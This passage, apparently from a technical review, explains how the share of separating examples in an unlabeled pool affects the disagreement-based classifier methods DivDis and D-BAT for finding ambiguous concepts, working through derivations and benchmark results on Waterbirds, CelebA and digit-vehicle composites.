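# How the make-up of the unlabeled data affects disagreement-based detection of ambiguous concepts

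## How do disagreement-based methods use unlabeled data?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, which it usually learns from examples that people have labeled. The labels can leave the categories ambiguous, because two different rules can fit every labeled example and still give different answers on kinds of input that the examples did not include. Disagreement-based methods look for such rules by training several classifiers on the same labels while rewarding them for giving different answers on a separate set of unlabeled examples.

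The two best-known methods of this kind are DivDis, introduced in *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022), and D-BAT (Diversity-By-disAgreement Training), introduced in *Agree to Disagree* (Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues, 2022). *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) later proposed ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), which requires disagreement on only some of the unlabeled examples.

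### One set of labels, two concepts

The usual test case is Waterbirds, a set of composite pictures, each showing a waterbird or a landbird against a water or land background. In the standard training set, the background matches the bird 95% of the time. Lee and colleagues made a harder version, Waterbirds-CC, by deleting the mismatched pictures from the training data, so waterbirds appear only on water and landbirds only on land. These labeled training pictures are the source data.

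A concept is a rule that assigns labels to inputs, and at least two concepts fit this source data perfectly: "contains a waterbird" and "has a water background". More pictures of the same kind would not help to choose between them. Lee and colleagues formalize this with the set of all functions whose average error on the source distribution is at most some small number ε. By construction, any two functions in this set give nearly the same answers on source examples, including held-out ones, so source accuracy gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

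| | Water background | Land background |
|---|---|---|
| **Waterbird** | In the source data. Both concepts give "waterbird". | Only in unlabeled data. The bird concept gives "waterbird", the background concept "landbird". |
| **Landbird** | Only in unlabeled data. The bird concept gives "landbird", the background concept "waterbird". | In the source data. Both concepts give "landbird". |

Concept ambiguity occurs when two or more concepts fit the source data but give different labels on new inputs, as in the table. When the intended concept and its rival agree on every source example, the data has a complete spurious correlation. It is called "spurious" because the link between background and label belongs to the training data and may not hold outside it. The 95% version of Waterbirds is a milder case because it includes a few labeled pictures whose background doesn't match the bird, and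 a learner could in principle use them to determine which concept is intended.

Ordinary training produces a classifier that relies on one concept, with no sign that another also fit the labels. Neural networks tend to rely on the predictive feature that is simplest to learn, which researchers call simplicity bias, and in Waterbirds this tends to be the background. On Waterbirds-CC, Lee and colleagues measured worst-group accuracy, a classifier's accuracy in the cell of the table where it does worst. An ordinary network scored 7.0%. Training two networks independently and using a few labels to choose the better one gave 36.0%; random variation between training runs was evidently too small for either network to learn the other concept. DivDis scored 82.4%.

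This kind of ambiguity also occurs in datasets that weren't designed to contain it. In a large public collection of chest X-rays, many patients with pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) already have a chest drain as treatment. A classifier that learns to detect drains can do well on this data but will do badly on untreated patients, who are the ones who need a diagnosis.

### The pool and its mix rate

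The unlabeled examples, called the pool, usually come from the setting where the classifier will be used. For Waterbirds, the pool includes all four cells of the table. Pictures in the two mismatched cells are separating examples, because their label depends on which rival concept is used, and pictures in the matched cells are aligned examples.

Lee and colleagues treat two functions that fit the source data as the same function if they give the same label to every example in the pool. This makes the search manageable, because comparing two finite lists of predictions is far easier than comparing two functions over all possible images. It also means that the method ignores any difference that doesn't change a label in the pool. If the pool contains no ducks on dry land and no sparrows over the sea, the method treats "bird" and "background" as the same function, however much they differ on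 other images.

So the share of separating examples matters, and Daniels and colleagues call it the mix rate. For two concepts $C_1$ and $C_2$ it is

$$r = \Pr_{x \sim \text{pool}}\left[\,C_1(x) \neq C_2(x)\,\right],$$

the probability that a randomly drawn pool example $x$ gets different labels from the two concepts. With more than two concepts, an example counts if any two of them differ on it. Suppose a pool of 1,000 pictures has 100 waterbirds on land, 150 landbirds on water and 750 matched pictures. The mix rate is 0.25, and the two mismatched cells contribute 0.10 and 0.15 to it.

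Some papers count from the other end. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, use the spurious ratio, the share of examples on which the intended and the spurious concept agree. For two concepts it is one minus the mix rate, 0.75 in the example. (The "mix ratio" in the DivDis paper is something else again: it describes how far the source data has moved toward the make-up of the target data.)

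A mix rate depends on both the pool and the concepts being compared. The same 1,000 pictures might have a mix rate of 0.25 for bird against background and 0.02 for bird against time of day. Counting the separating examples therefore requires knowing the rival concepts, which are what the methods are meant to find. In benchmarks, the experimenters know the concepts and can set the rate. The DivDis and D-BAT experiments both used the Waterbirds validation set as a pool, where half of each kind of bird appears on the mismatched background, giving a mix rate of 0.5. For the chest X-rays, Lee and colleagues sampled the pool so that it had equal numbers of images with and without drains. The benefit was still small. On positive cases without a drain, DivDis raised the AUC (the probability that the classifier ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one) from 0.717 to 0.737.

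### DivDis: independent heads on shared features

DivDis trains a single neural network that ends in several heads. The shared body of the network turns an image into a list of numbers, its features. Each head is a small classifier that reads those features and returns a probability for each label. Lee and colleagues used two heads in most of their experiments. At every training step the network processes a batch of source examples and a batch of pool examples, and training adjusts its weights to lower this total:

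$$\text{total} = \sum_i \Big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{xent}}(f_i) + \lambda_2\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}(f_i)\Big] + \sum_{i \neq j} \lambda_1\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{MI}}(f_i, f_j)$$

Here $f_i$ is the $i$th head, and the user sets the weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$. The term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{xent}}$ is the cross-entropy on source examples, the standard penalty for giving the correct label a low probability, and it makes every head fit the labels.

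The term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{MI}}$ supplies the pressure to differ. It is the mutual information between two heads' predictions on the pool:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MI}}(f_i, f_j) = D_{\text{KL}}\big(\,p(\hat{y}_i, \hat{y}_j)\;\|\;p(\hat{y}_i) \otimes p(\hat{y}_j)\,\big)$$

Here $\hat{y}_i$ is the label that head $i$ predicts for a pool example. The joint distribution $p(\hat{y}_i, \hat{y}_j)$ gives the frequency of each pair of predictions, such as "waterbird" from one head and "landbird" from the other. The product $p(\hat{y}_i) \otimes p(\hat{y}_j)$ gives the frequencies we would see if the heads kept their overall rates of "waterbird" but predicted independently. $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the joint distribution is from that product, and is zero only when the two are equal. The loss is therefore zero when knowing one head's prediction doesn't help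 predict the other's.

Mutual information is not the same as agreement, as a small calculation shows. In this example, each cell of the table contains a quarter of the pool's pictures, and the heads give confident answers.

| Behavior of the two heads on the pool | Share of pictures with different labels | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| Both sort by background | 0 | 0.69 |
| One sorts by background, the other gives the exact opposite | 1 | 0.69 |
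| One sorts by background, the other by bird | 0.5 | 0 |
| One sorts by background, the other answers "landbird" every time | 0.5 | 0 |

Lee and colleagues intentionally give a head that always contradicts its partner the same penalty as a head that copies it. Although two contradicting heads disagree on every image in the pool, they use the same feature, so the pair has found only one concept.

The last row is a problem. A head that gives one answer to the whole pool is independent of everything, and the mutual information term cannot tell it apart from a head that has learned about birds. Hence the class-balance term,

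$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}(f_i) = D_{\text{KL}}\big(\,p(\hat{y}_i)\;\|\;p(y)\,\big),$$

which penalizes a head when its overall split between labels on the pool drifts away from a prior $p(y)$. The user chooses the prior, and the label frequencies of the source data are the natural choice if the pool should have similar ones. Lee and colleagues treat the term as optional. Without it, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds-CC averaged 77.5% instead of 82.4%, though the runs without it varied enough that the gap may be partly noise.

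A head can also minimize its mutual information with its partner on the pool without distinguishing any concept there. If it gives fifty-fifty odds on every pool picture, the mutual information is zero, and with a balanced prior it satisfies the class-balance term as well. Daniels and colleagues make the related criticism that nothing in the DivDis loss rewards confident answers on the pool, and they blame this for heads that blend two concepts instead of separating them.

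Lee and colleagues tracked two heads during training on a toy version of the problem that used points on a plane instead of images. The labeled points filled two diagonally opposite quadrants, and the unlabeled pool covered all four. For roughly the first hundred iterations, the heads learned the same boundary, and the mutual information between them rose as both fitted the labels. Then it fell as the boundaries diverged, with one head relying on the horizontal coordinate and the other on the vertical. A run with 20 heads produced a range of boundaries, including the diagonal that uses both coordinates. Even here, "two concepts" is a simplification, because blends of the two fit the labels equally well.

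After this diversifying stage, the disambiguating stage needs a person, or some other source of new information, to choose among the heads. DivDis ranks the pool examples by how far apart the heads' predictions are, obtains the true labels of the top few, and keeps the head that gets the most right. The default was 16 labels, but one was enough on a task with composite images of a digit and a vehicle. If one head predicts from the digit and the other from the vehicle, the true label of any image on which they clearly disagree shows which head to keep.

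Labeling randomly chosen pool examples also works, but less efficiently. Lee and colleagues prove that $2(\log 2N - \log \delta)/\Delta^2$ random labels suffice to find the best of $N$ heads with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $\Delta$ is the gap in error rate between the best head and the runner-up. For two heads, a gap of 0.4 and 95% confidence, this is about 55 labels. A person can also choose a head without new labels by inspecting a map of the image regions that each head relies on.

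If no head learned the intended concept at the earlier stage, none of these options for choosing among the heads can recover it, as Benoit and colleagues observe.

### D-BAT: a second model that contradicts the first

D-BAT uses separate models and trains them in sequence. The first, $h_1$, learns from the source data in the ordinary way, and simplicity bias will often make it a background classifier. With $h_1$ fixed, D-BAT trains $h_2$ to fit the same labels while disagreeing with $h_1$ on the pool:

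$$h_2^{\star} \in \arg\min_{h_2} \frac{1}{N}\Big(\sum_{(x,y)\in \hat{D}} \mathcal{L}(h_2(x), y) \;+\; \alpha \sum_{\tilde{x} \in \hat{D}_{\text{ood}}} \mathcal{A}_{\tilde{x}}(h_1, h_2)\Big)$$

$$\mathcal{A}_{\tilde{x}}(h_1, h_2) = -\log\Big(p^{(0)}_{h_1,\tilde{x}}\, p^{(1)}_{h_2,\tilde{x}} + p^{(1)}_{h_1,\tilde{x}}\, p^{(0)}_{h_2,\tilde{x}}\Big)$$

In the upper formula, $\hat{D}$ is the source data, with inputs $x$ and labels $y$, and $\hat{D}_{\text{ood}}$ is the pool of unlabeled examples $\tilde{x}$ ("ood" stands for "out of distribution"). $\mathcal{L}$ is the ordinary classification loss, $N$ is a normalizing count, and $\alpha$ sets how heavily agreement is penalized. In the lower formula, $p^{(1)}_{h_2,\tilde{x}}$ is the probability that $h_2$ assigns to label 1 on the pool example $\tilde{x}$, and the other symbols follow the same pattern. The sum inside the logarithm is the probability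 that the two models give different labels if each draws its label independently from its own probabilities. The penalty is the negative logarithm of this sum.

Suppose $h_1$ gives a pool picture a 95% chance of being a waterbird. If $h_2$ also gives it 95%, the chance of different labels is 0.095 and the penalty is about 2.35. The penalty falls to 0.69 if $h_2$ is unsure and gives 50%, and to about 0.10 if $h_2$ gives only 5%, a confident prediction of the opposite label.

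Pagliardini and colleagues derive this objective from a worst-case argument. They assume that some function fits the source labels and is also right about the pool. The error of $h_1$ on the pool is then its distance from that unknown function, and this cannot exceed its distance from the farthest function that fits the source labels. D-BAT therefore searches for the farthest one. If even that function barely differs from $h_1$ on the pool, $h_1$ must be nearly right there, but a large difference means $h_1$ could be badly wrong. The argument is sound for the true farthest function, but training only approximates it, and a poor search could make $h_1$ look safer than it is.

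They also prove that the method finds the other concept in an idealized version of the bird table. The source data has only the two matched cells, the pool has only the two mismatched ones, and $h_1$ classifies by background. On a waterbird over land, $h_1$ predicts "landbird", so $h_2$ must predict "waterbird" to disagree. On a landbird over water, $h_2$ must predict "landbird". Since $h_2$ must also fit the labels in the matched cells, it must classify by bird.

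The proof depends on a pool with no pictures in which the bird and background match. D-BAT penalizes $h_2$ for agreeing with $h_1$ on each pool example separately, so even a perfect bird classifier would be penalized for every waterbird on water, where $h_1$ is also right. DivDis uses only the overall pattern of answers across the pool. The two losses therefore suit different mix rates. The D-BAT paper counts summing over individual examples as a practical advantage because it works on small batches, while a good estimate of mutual information needs a large part of the pool. DivDis nevertheless estimates mutual information from each batch.

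Pagliardini and colleagues also tried training both models at once, but found it unstable. On a toy problem, both models missed the simplest solution and learned more complicated ones. The researchers prefer to keep the simplest classifier in the set, since nobody knows in advance whether the simple feature is the spurious one. To build a larger set, D-BAT adds one model at a time and trains it to disagree with all the earlier ones. Here, "head" means a classifier in either method, though in D-BAT each is a complete network.

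### Disagreement as a sign of ambiguity

To use these methods as a detector, one trains the heads, checks that all of them still predict held-out source labels well, and looks at the pool examples on which they differ. If those examples are ducks in the woods and sparrows over the sea, a person can quickly see that the labels don't determine whether the concept is the type of bird or the background. DivDis already includes much of this procedure in its active querying, which ranks the pool by disagreement.

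The inference is weaker than it looks, however. Two heads that fit the source data and differ on the pool do show that the labels fail to pin down a single function. But the loss paid the heads to differ, and a large network has plenty of freedom on inputs unlike those it has seen. Concept ambiguity is a stronger claim, namely that the heads correspond to rules that someone could have meant by the labels. There are two ways to get this wrong:

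- **Missed ambiguity**: the heads agree, or split along the wrong line, although rival concepts exist.
- **False alarm**: the heads disagree on the pool although no rival concept is at issue.

The same mechanism can make a disagreement-based method miss a real ambiguity or report a false one. Pagliardini and colleagues say that D-BAT fails when telling the pool from the source data is easier than learning a new feature. Suppose the pool pictures came from another camera and have a slight blue tint. Then $h_2$ can sort by background, as $h_1$ does, when there is no tint and do the reverse when there is. It fits every source label and contradicts $h_1$ on every pool picture without having learned anything about birds. If the source labels don't settle whether the concept is bird or background, the method misses that ambiguity. If the source data include enough mismatched pictures to settle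 the question, the disagreement is a false alarm. ACE can also fail this way, and Daniels and colleagues list disagreement over unrelated features among its fundamental limitations.

Lee and colleagues are more optimistic. They write that DivDis will not produce diverse functions where only one function can achieve low training loss. This is true but offers little protection, because it is hard to think of a case where only one function fits when the network is modern and the pool differs visibly from the source data. D-BAT's settings also suggest that disagreement is easy to produce. On Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from several hospitals in which the task is to find tumors, the best value of $\alpha$ was one millionth. Pagliardini and colleagues explain that large networks easily find shortcuts to disagreement, and that when the pool resembles the source data, too much pressure to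 disagree can force $h_2$ into plain mistakes. They chose $\alpha$ by accuracy on labeled validation data, but someone looking for an unknown ambiguity may have no such labels for the pool.

Building a detector was not the main aim of either paper. The DivDis abstract mentions "identifying and resolving ambiguity in data", but both papers mainly measure accuracy after a shift between training and use, and they usually report the best head. A high score means that one head came close to a concept the experimenters already had in mind. It does not measure how often the heads disagree when there is no rival concept, which would require running the methods on data of that kind and counting the disagreements.

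The D-BAT paper comes nearest to a detection test when it tests whether disagreement can flag unfamiliar inputs. Pagliardini and colleagues trained ensembles of four models on five of the ten object classes in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and used the other five classes as the unlabeled pool. They then tested the models on images from a different collection, CIFAR-100. Ordinary ensembles often gave their chosen class a probability above 0.9, whereas most of the D-BAT probabilities stayed below 0.7. This is a good result for flagging unfamiliar inputs. But two readings of the labels don't compete over a picture that belongs to none of the trained classes, so a detector of concept ambiguity that reacted the same way would raise a false alarm.

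## Which mix of unlabeled examples does each method assume?

Rival concepts may disagree on a tenth, half or all of the unlabeled pool. The DivDis and D-BAT losses each contain an assumption about this fraction, so the user doesn't specify it. One can find the assumption by checking whether heads that had learned the true concepts perfectly would achieve the lowest possible loss.

Daniels and colleagues call a loss proper, a term from the theory of scoring probability forecasts, if no pair of heads has a lower loss than the correct pair. The correct pair might be, for example, a perfect bird classifier and a perfect background classifier. Under an improper loss, some wrong pair has a lower loss, and a more thorough search makes training more likely to end at that pair.

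A proper loss is necessary for finding the concepts reliably, but it is not sufficient. Ordinary training with no disagreement term is proper at every mix rate, as Daniels and colleagues point out, because the bird classifier and the background classifier both fit the source labels perfectly. But two copies of the background classifier fit them just as well.

### DivDis needs independent concepts

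Let $p$ be the share of the pool to which the first concept gives label 0, and $q$ the share to which the second does. For Waterbirds, label 0 could mean "landbird" for one concept and "land background" for the other. Let $a$ be the share on which both give label 0. The first concept then gives 0 and the second 1 on a share $p-a$ of the pool, and the reverse happens on a share $q-a$. Adding these gives the mix rate:

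$$r = p + q - 2a.$$

Mutual information is never negative, and it is zero only when the two sets of labels are statistically independent. Some pair of heads can nearly always reach zero, for instance if one of them gives the same answer to the whole pool. So the true concepts minimize the mutual information only if their own mutual information is zero. Independence means $a = pq$, and substituting this into the formula for $r$ gives the only mix rate at which it can hold:

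$$r^{*} = p(1-q) + (1-p)q.$$

Conversely, a mix rate of $r^*$ implies that the concepts are independent. For fixed $p$ and $q$, the mix rate determines $a$, so a mix rate of $r^*$ gives $a = pq$, which is enough for independence when there are only two labels. Daniels and colleagues reach the same conclusion by showing that the covariance of the two concepts is $(r^*-r)/2$. The mutual information term in DivDis is therefore proper at exactly one mix rate.

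When each concept splits the pool evenly, $p = q = 0.5$ and $r^* = 0.5$. The mutual information of the true pair is then $\ln 2 + r\ln r + (1-r)\ln(1-r)$ in nats (units based on the natural logarithm).

| Mix rate | Correlation between the concepts on the pool | Mutual information of the true pair |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.37 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | −0.5 | 0.13 |
| 1 | −1 | 0.69 |

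At a mix rate of 1, where the pool contains only mismatched pictures, the true pair of a bird classifier and a background classifier gets the same penalty as two identical heads. Lee and colleagues chose mutual information so that a head could not be rewarded for inverting the other head's answers. But on mismatched pictures, the bird classifier's answers are the exact opposite of the background classifier's. The loss depends only on the answers, so it penalizes the true pair as if one head were a trivial inversion of the other.

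Wrong pairs of heads can also reach zero mutual information at the ideal mix rate. Suppose a pool has the four kinds of Waterbirds picture in equal numbers, and half the birds of each kind face left. One head sorts by bird when the bird faces left and by background when it faces right, and the other head does the reverse. Both are correct on every matched picture, they disagree on every mismatched one, and each outputs "waterbird" half the time. Their mutual information is therefore zero, as it is for the true pair. Networks are unlikely to learn such a convoluted rule because they tend to learn simple ones, but the loss does not rule it out.

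For a pool of $n$ examples, Benoit and colleagues construct $2n-1$ labelings such that no two agree on more than half the pool and none is correct on more than half of it. If the true labels of four examples are 0000, the seven labelings are 1111, 0011, 1100, 0101, 1010, 0110 and 1001. Some pairs are independent and others disagree on every example, so the set contains both kinds of diversity, yet no labeling beats guessing. For networks flexible enough to give the pool any labels, a low disagreement loss is therefore no evidence that either head has learned a concept.

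### Class imbalance moves the target

The familiar figure of 0.5 requires only one of the concepts to be balanced. If $q = 0.5$, the formula gives $r^* = 0.5$ whatever $p$ is. In the usual Waterbirds pool, for example, landbirds appear in 79% of the pictures, but land backgrounds appear in only 50%. The pool's mix rate is also 0.5, so it happens to suit DivDis.

In CelebA-CC, a set of celebrity photographs, neither concept is balanced. The intended concept is hair color and the rival is gender. The source data has only blond women and dark-haired men. Blond men are very rare, so dark-haired women make up nearly all the separating examples. At a mix rate of 0.5, dark-haired women are 49% of the pool and blond men are 1%. Daniels and colleagues varied the mix rate while keeping this ratio fixed, and calculated $r^*$ for each pool.

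| Actual mix rate | Mix rate needed for independence ($r^*$) | Share with label 0 by gender ($q$) | Share with label 0 by hair color ($p$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| 0.25 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.86 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.92 |
| 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.98 |

The target moves because adding dark-haired women to the pool changes how often each concept gives each label. The actual and required rates meet at 0.75, so a CelebA-CC pool with a mix rate of 0.5 is slightly off target for DivDis, though it looks ideal. In Multi-NLI-CC-Binary, the task is to spot contradictions between paired sentences, and the rival cue is the presence of a negation word. There, $r^*$ runs from 0.21 to 0.88 over the same range, and the two rates meet at 0.5.

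Imbalance also changes the size of the penalty for a mismatch. Based on the group shares in CelebA-CC, the true pair's mutual information is about 0.04 nats at a mix rate of 0.5 and 0.10 at a mix rate of 1, compared with 0 and 0.69 in the balanced case. At a mix rate of 1, nearly every picture shows a dark-haired woman, so the labels for both concepts are almost constant and share little information. The low penalty is only mildly reassuring, since a head that gives the same answer for every picture would also get a low penalty.

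Nobody can calculate $r^*$ in advance for an unknown rival. An ordinary classifier's predictions on the pool can be used to estimate one concept's label rate, but the other rate belongs to the concept that the method is supposed to discover. Even if both rates were known, the formula would give the mix rate that DivDis needs, which may differ from the pool's actual mix rate.

DivDis's optional class-balance term, which penalizes each head for departing from a preset split between the labels, adds a further condition. The proof by Daniels and colleagues covers only the mutual information term. The class-balance term uses the same prior for every head, but the true concepts may have different label rates. In the usual Waterbirds pool, a prior of 79% "landbird" fits the bird concept, but a perfect background classifier, which answers "landbird" half the time, would incur a penalty of about 0.2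 nats before weighting. So the full loss can be improper even at $r^*$. But Lee and colleagues found that their results depended little on the choice of prior, so this may matter less in practice than a wrong mix rate.

### D-BAT needs concepts that never agree

D-BAT's agreement penalty on a pool example reaches its minimum of zero only when the two models are certain to give different labels. A perfect bird classifier and a perfect background classifier meet this condition on every separating example. On an aligned example they are certain to give the same label, and the penalty is infinite. A model and its exact inverse, on the other hand, score zero on any pool. The true pair can match that score only if the pool has no aligned examples, so Daniels and colleagues conclude that D-BAT's loss is proper if and only if the mix rate is 1. (ACE's loss, by contrast, can be proper over a range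 of mix rates.)

D-BAT's theorem has the same condition, because its proof covers only a pool made up entirely of mismatched examples, half of each kind. In their commentary on the theorem, Pagliardini and colleagues require only that the pool be diverse enough to contain the features "in different combinations", which they call counterfactual correlations. A pool with equal numbers of all four kinds of Waterbirds picture meets this looser requirement but not the theorem's condition. The theorem also assumes that the first model relies on exactly one of the features. If the first model has learned a blend of bird and background, a second model that contradicts it on every mismatched picture learns the complementary blend.

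Real networks never assign a probability of exactly zero, so the penalty on aligned examples is finite. When both models are 95% confident, as in the earlier example, the penalty is about 2.35 on an aligned example and 0.10 on a separating one. The true pair's average penalty is then 2.13 at a mix rate of 0.1, 1.23 at 0.5 and 0.10 at 1. A second model that gives fifty-fifty odds on every pool example has a penalty of 0.69 at any mix rate. A good bird classifier therefore has a lower average penalty than the fifty-fifty model only when the mix rate exceeds about 0.74.

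That comparison leaves out the source labels, which pull in the other direction. Suppose the matched pictures in the pool look just like the source pictures, the first model is completely certain of its answers, and the second can learn any labeling of the four cells. Let $u$ be the probability that the second model gives to the correct label on a matched picture. With source and pool examples sampled equally often, its average cost on matched pictures is

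$$-\ln u \;-\; \alpha(1-r)\ln(1-u).$$

The first term is the ordinary classification loss on the source data. The second is the penalty for agreeing with the first model, weighted by $\alpha$ and by the share of the pool that is matched. The cost is lowest at

$$u = \frac{1}{1+\alpha(1-r)}.$$

On mismatched pictures only the agreement penalty applies, so the second model contradicts the background classifier and labels the bird correctly. Although the loss is improper, the model therefore gives the correct label the higher probability in all four cells as long as $\alpha(1-r)$ is below 1, but that probability is too low in the matched cells. At a mix rate of 0.5, $\alpha$ must be below 2. Pagliardini and colleagues found that $10^{-4}$ worked best on Waterbirds, which had this mix rate, so their $\alpha$ was well below the limit.

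However, the calculation assumes that training reaches the minimum. A small $\alpha$ also weakens the pressure on the separating examples, and this pressure moves the second model away from the simplest feature. Benoit and colleagues tried several values of $\alpha$ on composite images of digits and vehicles, and larger values generally gave better accuracy.

Both properness proofs cover only two concepts, and the methods diverge further with three. If three concepts are balanced and pairwise independent, each pair disagrees on half the pool. Exactly two of the three pairs disagree whenever the concepts are not unanimous, so the overall mix rate has to be 0.75 for DivDis. No mix rate works for D-BAT. With two possible labels, at least two of any three heads must agree on each example, so three true concepts always incur a penalty. If the first two models already contradict each other on every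 pool example, the third can do no better on the pool than predict fifty-fifty odds.

### The two assumptions on a square

The proofs show when the true concepts stop being the best answer, but not what replaces them. Benoit and colleagues work out the replacement for a case where each input is a point in a square and each classifier is a straight line through the square's center.

The true concept gives label 1 to the right half of the square, and the spurious concept gives label 1 to the bottom half. They agree in the top-left quadrant, where both give 0, and in the bottom-right quadrant, where both give 1. The labeled source points fill these two quadrants. The concepts disagree in the other two quadrants, which contain the separating examples. The first head is the spurious concept, whose boundary is a horizontal line. Training could give the second head any boundary from horizontal to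 vertical, turning counterclockwise, and it would still fit all the source labels.

For a fair comparison with D-BAT, Benoit and colleagues use DivDis-Seq, a version of DivDis that trains one head at a time, as D-BAT does. They build the pool from the two separating quadrants plus a strip of each aligned quadrant next to the vertical midline. The width of the strips sets the spurious ratio $s$, the share of aligned examples in the pool. They consider values of $s$ from 0 to 0.5, which correspond to mix rates from 1 down to 0.5.

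#### Where DivDis-Seq puts the line

Every line through the center of this pool splits the points evenly between the two labels, so the class-balance term has no effect. The two heads' predictions are independent exactly when they differ on half the pool.

It is enough to look at the top half of the square, since the bottom half mirrors it. The top half has a width of 2 and a height of 1. The part that belongs to the pool has area $1/(1-s)$, made up of the whole top-right quadrant, with area 1, and the strip to its left. Suppose the second head's line leans to the right of vertical and meets the top edge at a horizontal distance $t$ from the midline. The triangle between the line and the midline has area $t/2$. In the top half, the first head always gives label 0, and the second gives label 1 only to the right of its line. So they disagree on an area of $1 - t/2$. Setting this equal to half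 the pool gives

$$1-\frac{t}{2} = \frac{1}{2(1-s)}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad t = \frac{1-2s}{1-s}.$$

The line's angle from the horizontal is therefore $\pi/2 - \arctan\frac{1-2s}{1-s}$, which is the formula that Benoit and colleagues report. The second head is wrong in the triangle and in its mirror image, which together have area $t$. Dividing by the square's total area of 4 gives its error when all four quadrants count equally:

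$$\text{error} = \frac{1-2s}{4(1-s)}.$$

| Spurious ratio | Mix rate | Angle of the second head's line | Error on the balanced square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 45° | 25% |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 56° | 16.7% |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 72° | 8.3% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 90° (the true concept) | 0 |

Even the worst of these heads is more accurate than the first head, which is wrong on half the square. But at a mix rate of 1, DivDis-Seq learns a diagonal boundary, a blend of the two concepts that no labeler would have intended. The true boundary disagrees with the first head on the whole pool, but the method favors heads whose predictions are independent, so the learned boundary tilts until the two heads disagree on only half the pool.

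A small mismatch can cause a noticeable error even when the mutual information of the true pair is close to its ideal value of zero. At a mix rate of 0.55, the mutual information is only 0.005 nats, but the error is already 4.5%. This is because the position of the minimum moves roughly in proportion to the mismatch, while the penalty at the true concept grows with the square of the mismatch.

The proposition covers mix rates only down to 0.5. Suppose instead that the separating quadrants hold only 20% of the pool. A line that fits the source labels can then disagree with the first head on at most that 20%, and only the vertical line reaches this limit. This isn't enough for independence, but no other line that fits the labels comes closer, so the true concept is still the best available answer. The loss is improper here, but the restriction to straight lines prevents the error. A flexible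 network has other ways to lower the mutual information, such as relabeling some aligned pool examples or giving uncertain answers, so DivDis may be less safe at low mix rates on images than on the square.

Benoit and colleagues have no proof for ordinary DivDis, in which both heads move at once. In their experiments, it found both concepts at a mix rate of 0.5 but not the true one at a mix rate of 1. The geometry may explain this. At 0.5, the two lines must disagree on all of both separating quadrants, and only the horizontal and vertical lines do this while fitting the labels. At 1, they must disagree on half of those quadrants, which infinitely many pairs do, including lines at about 27° and 63° but not the true pair.

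#### Why D-BAT turns too far

If the pool contains only separating examples, D-BAT's second line must contradict the first head throughout the top-right and bottom-left quadrants. This is true of every line from the vertical counterclockwise to the inverted horizontal, which gives label 1 to the top half instead of the bottom half. Of these lines, only the vertical also fits the source labels, so D-BAT finds the true concept.

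If the pool also includes some points from the top-left quadrant, the first head and the true concept both give them label 0. D-BAT penalizes that agreement, and the line can avoid the penalty only by turning further counterclockwise, past the vertical, until the new points get label 1. This puts labeled source points on the wrong side as well.

In the mathematical version, heads are completely certain, so each agreement carries an infinite penalty that no source loss can outweigh. The line therefore jumps all the way to the inverted spurious concept as soon as the pool includes the aligned strips. Benoit and colleagues conclude that this happens for any $\alpha$, but that depends on the infinite penalty. They add that for heads with graded probabilities, $\alpha$ has to be large enough to enforce disagreement. When they trained linear classifiers on 500 labeled points and 5,000 pool points,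 the line turned gradually, from vertical at a mix rate of 1 to the inverted horizontal at 0.5, the mix rate at which DivDis-Seq found the true concept.

The inverted concept is wrong on half the square, as the original spurious concept was, but it gets every separating example right and every source example wrong. A check on held-out source labels would expose this immediately, but it would not expose the tilted DivDis-Seq line, which fits the source labels perfectly at every mix rate from 0.5 to 1. The DivDis-Seq failure is therefore harder to notice for someone looking for concept ambiguity, because the heads disagree on half the pool, which correctly suggests an ambiguity, but the second head represents the wrong rival concept.

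The same difference appeared when Benoit and colleagues replaced the straight lines with small three-layer neural networks. At mix rates of 0.75 and 0.5, D-BAT's second network misclassified source data, while DivDis-Seq's boundary shifted but still agreed with the labels. D-BAT's errors, which serve as a warning, depend on aligned pool examples resembling the source data, so a difference such as the blue tint described earlier would remove them.

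## How much accuracy is lost when the mix is different?

The lines on the square show which way each method errs, but real networks are more flexible than straight lines, and training only approximately minimizes a loss. Measuring the loss of accuracy in practice requires holding the source data fixed, changing only the make-up of the pool, and retraining at each mix rate. Benoit and colleagues did this first, and Daniels and colleagues later ran a broader version.

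The original DivDis paper doesn't test how accuracy changes with the make-up of the unlabeled pool, although two of its plots look as if they do. The first varies the "mix ratio" of the labeled source data, not the pool. With a complete spurious correlation, DivDis scored above 75% on composite images of digits and vehicles, while ordinary training did no better than guessing. The second plot varies the label split that the class-balance term aims for. Even a badly wrong split of 0.1 gave nearly 80% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds.

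The pool stayed the same in both plots and was favorable to DivDis. The toy quadrants, the digit-and-vehicle images and the Waterbirds validation set all have a mix rate of 0.5, which DivDis needs on these tasks.

Lee and colleagues' experiments on celebrity photographs come closer to testing the effect of the mix rate, though not by design. They built four tasks from different pairs of attributes and used the original validation photographs as the pool, so the mix rate was the share of photographs that had one attribute without the other. With "mouth slightly open" as the label and "wearing lipstick" as the rival, DivDis raised worst-group accuracy from 57.0% to 85.6%. With "wavy hair" and "high cheekbones", DivDis lowered it from 71.9% to 67.1%. The mix rates presumably differed, but so did the difficulty of the attributes, so these results do not isolate the effect of the mix rate. None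 of the four pairs is hair color and gender, the pair used in both later studies, so the CelebA-CC scores are not comparable across the papers.

### Digits joined to vehicles or clothes

Benoit and colleagues worked mainly with composite images that join a handwritten 0 or 1 from MNIST to a car or truck from CIFAR-10. In the source data, 0s always appear with cars and 1s with trucks. The vehicle is the intended concept, and the digit is the rival, which is much easier to learn. A second version replaces the vehicles with coats and dresses from Fashion-MNIST.

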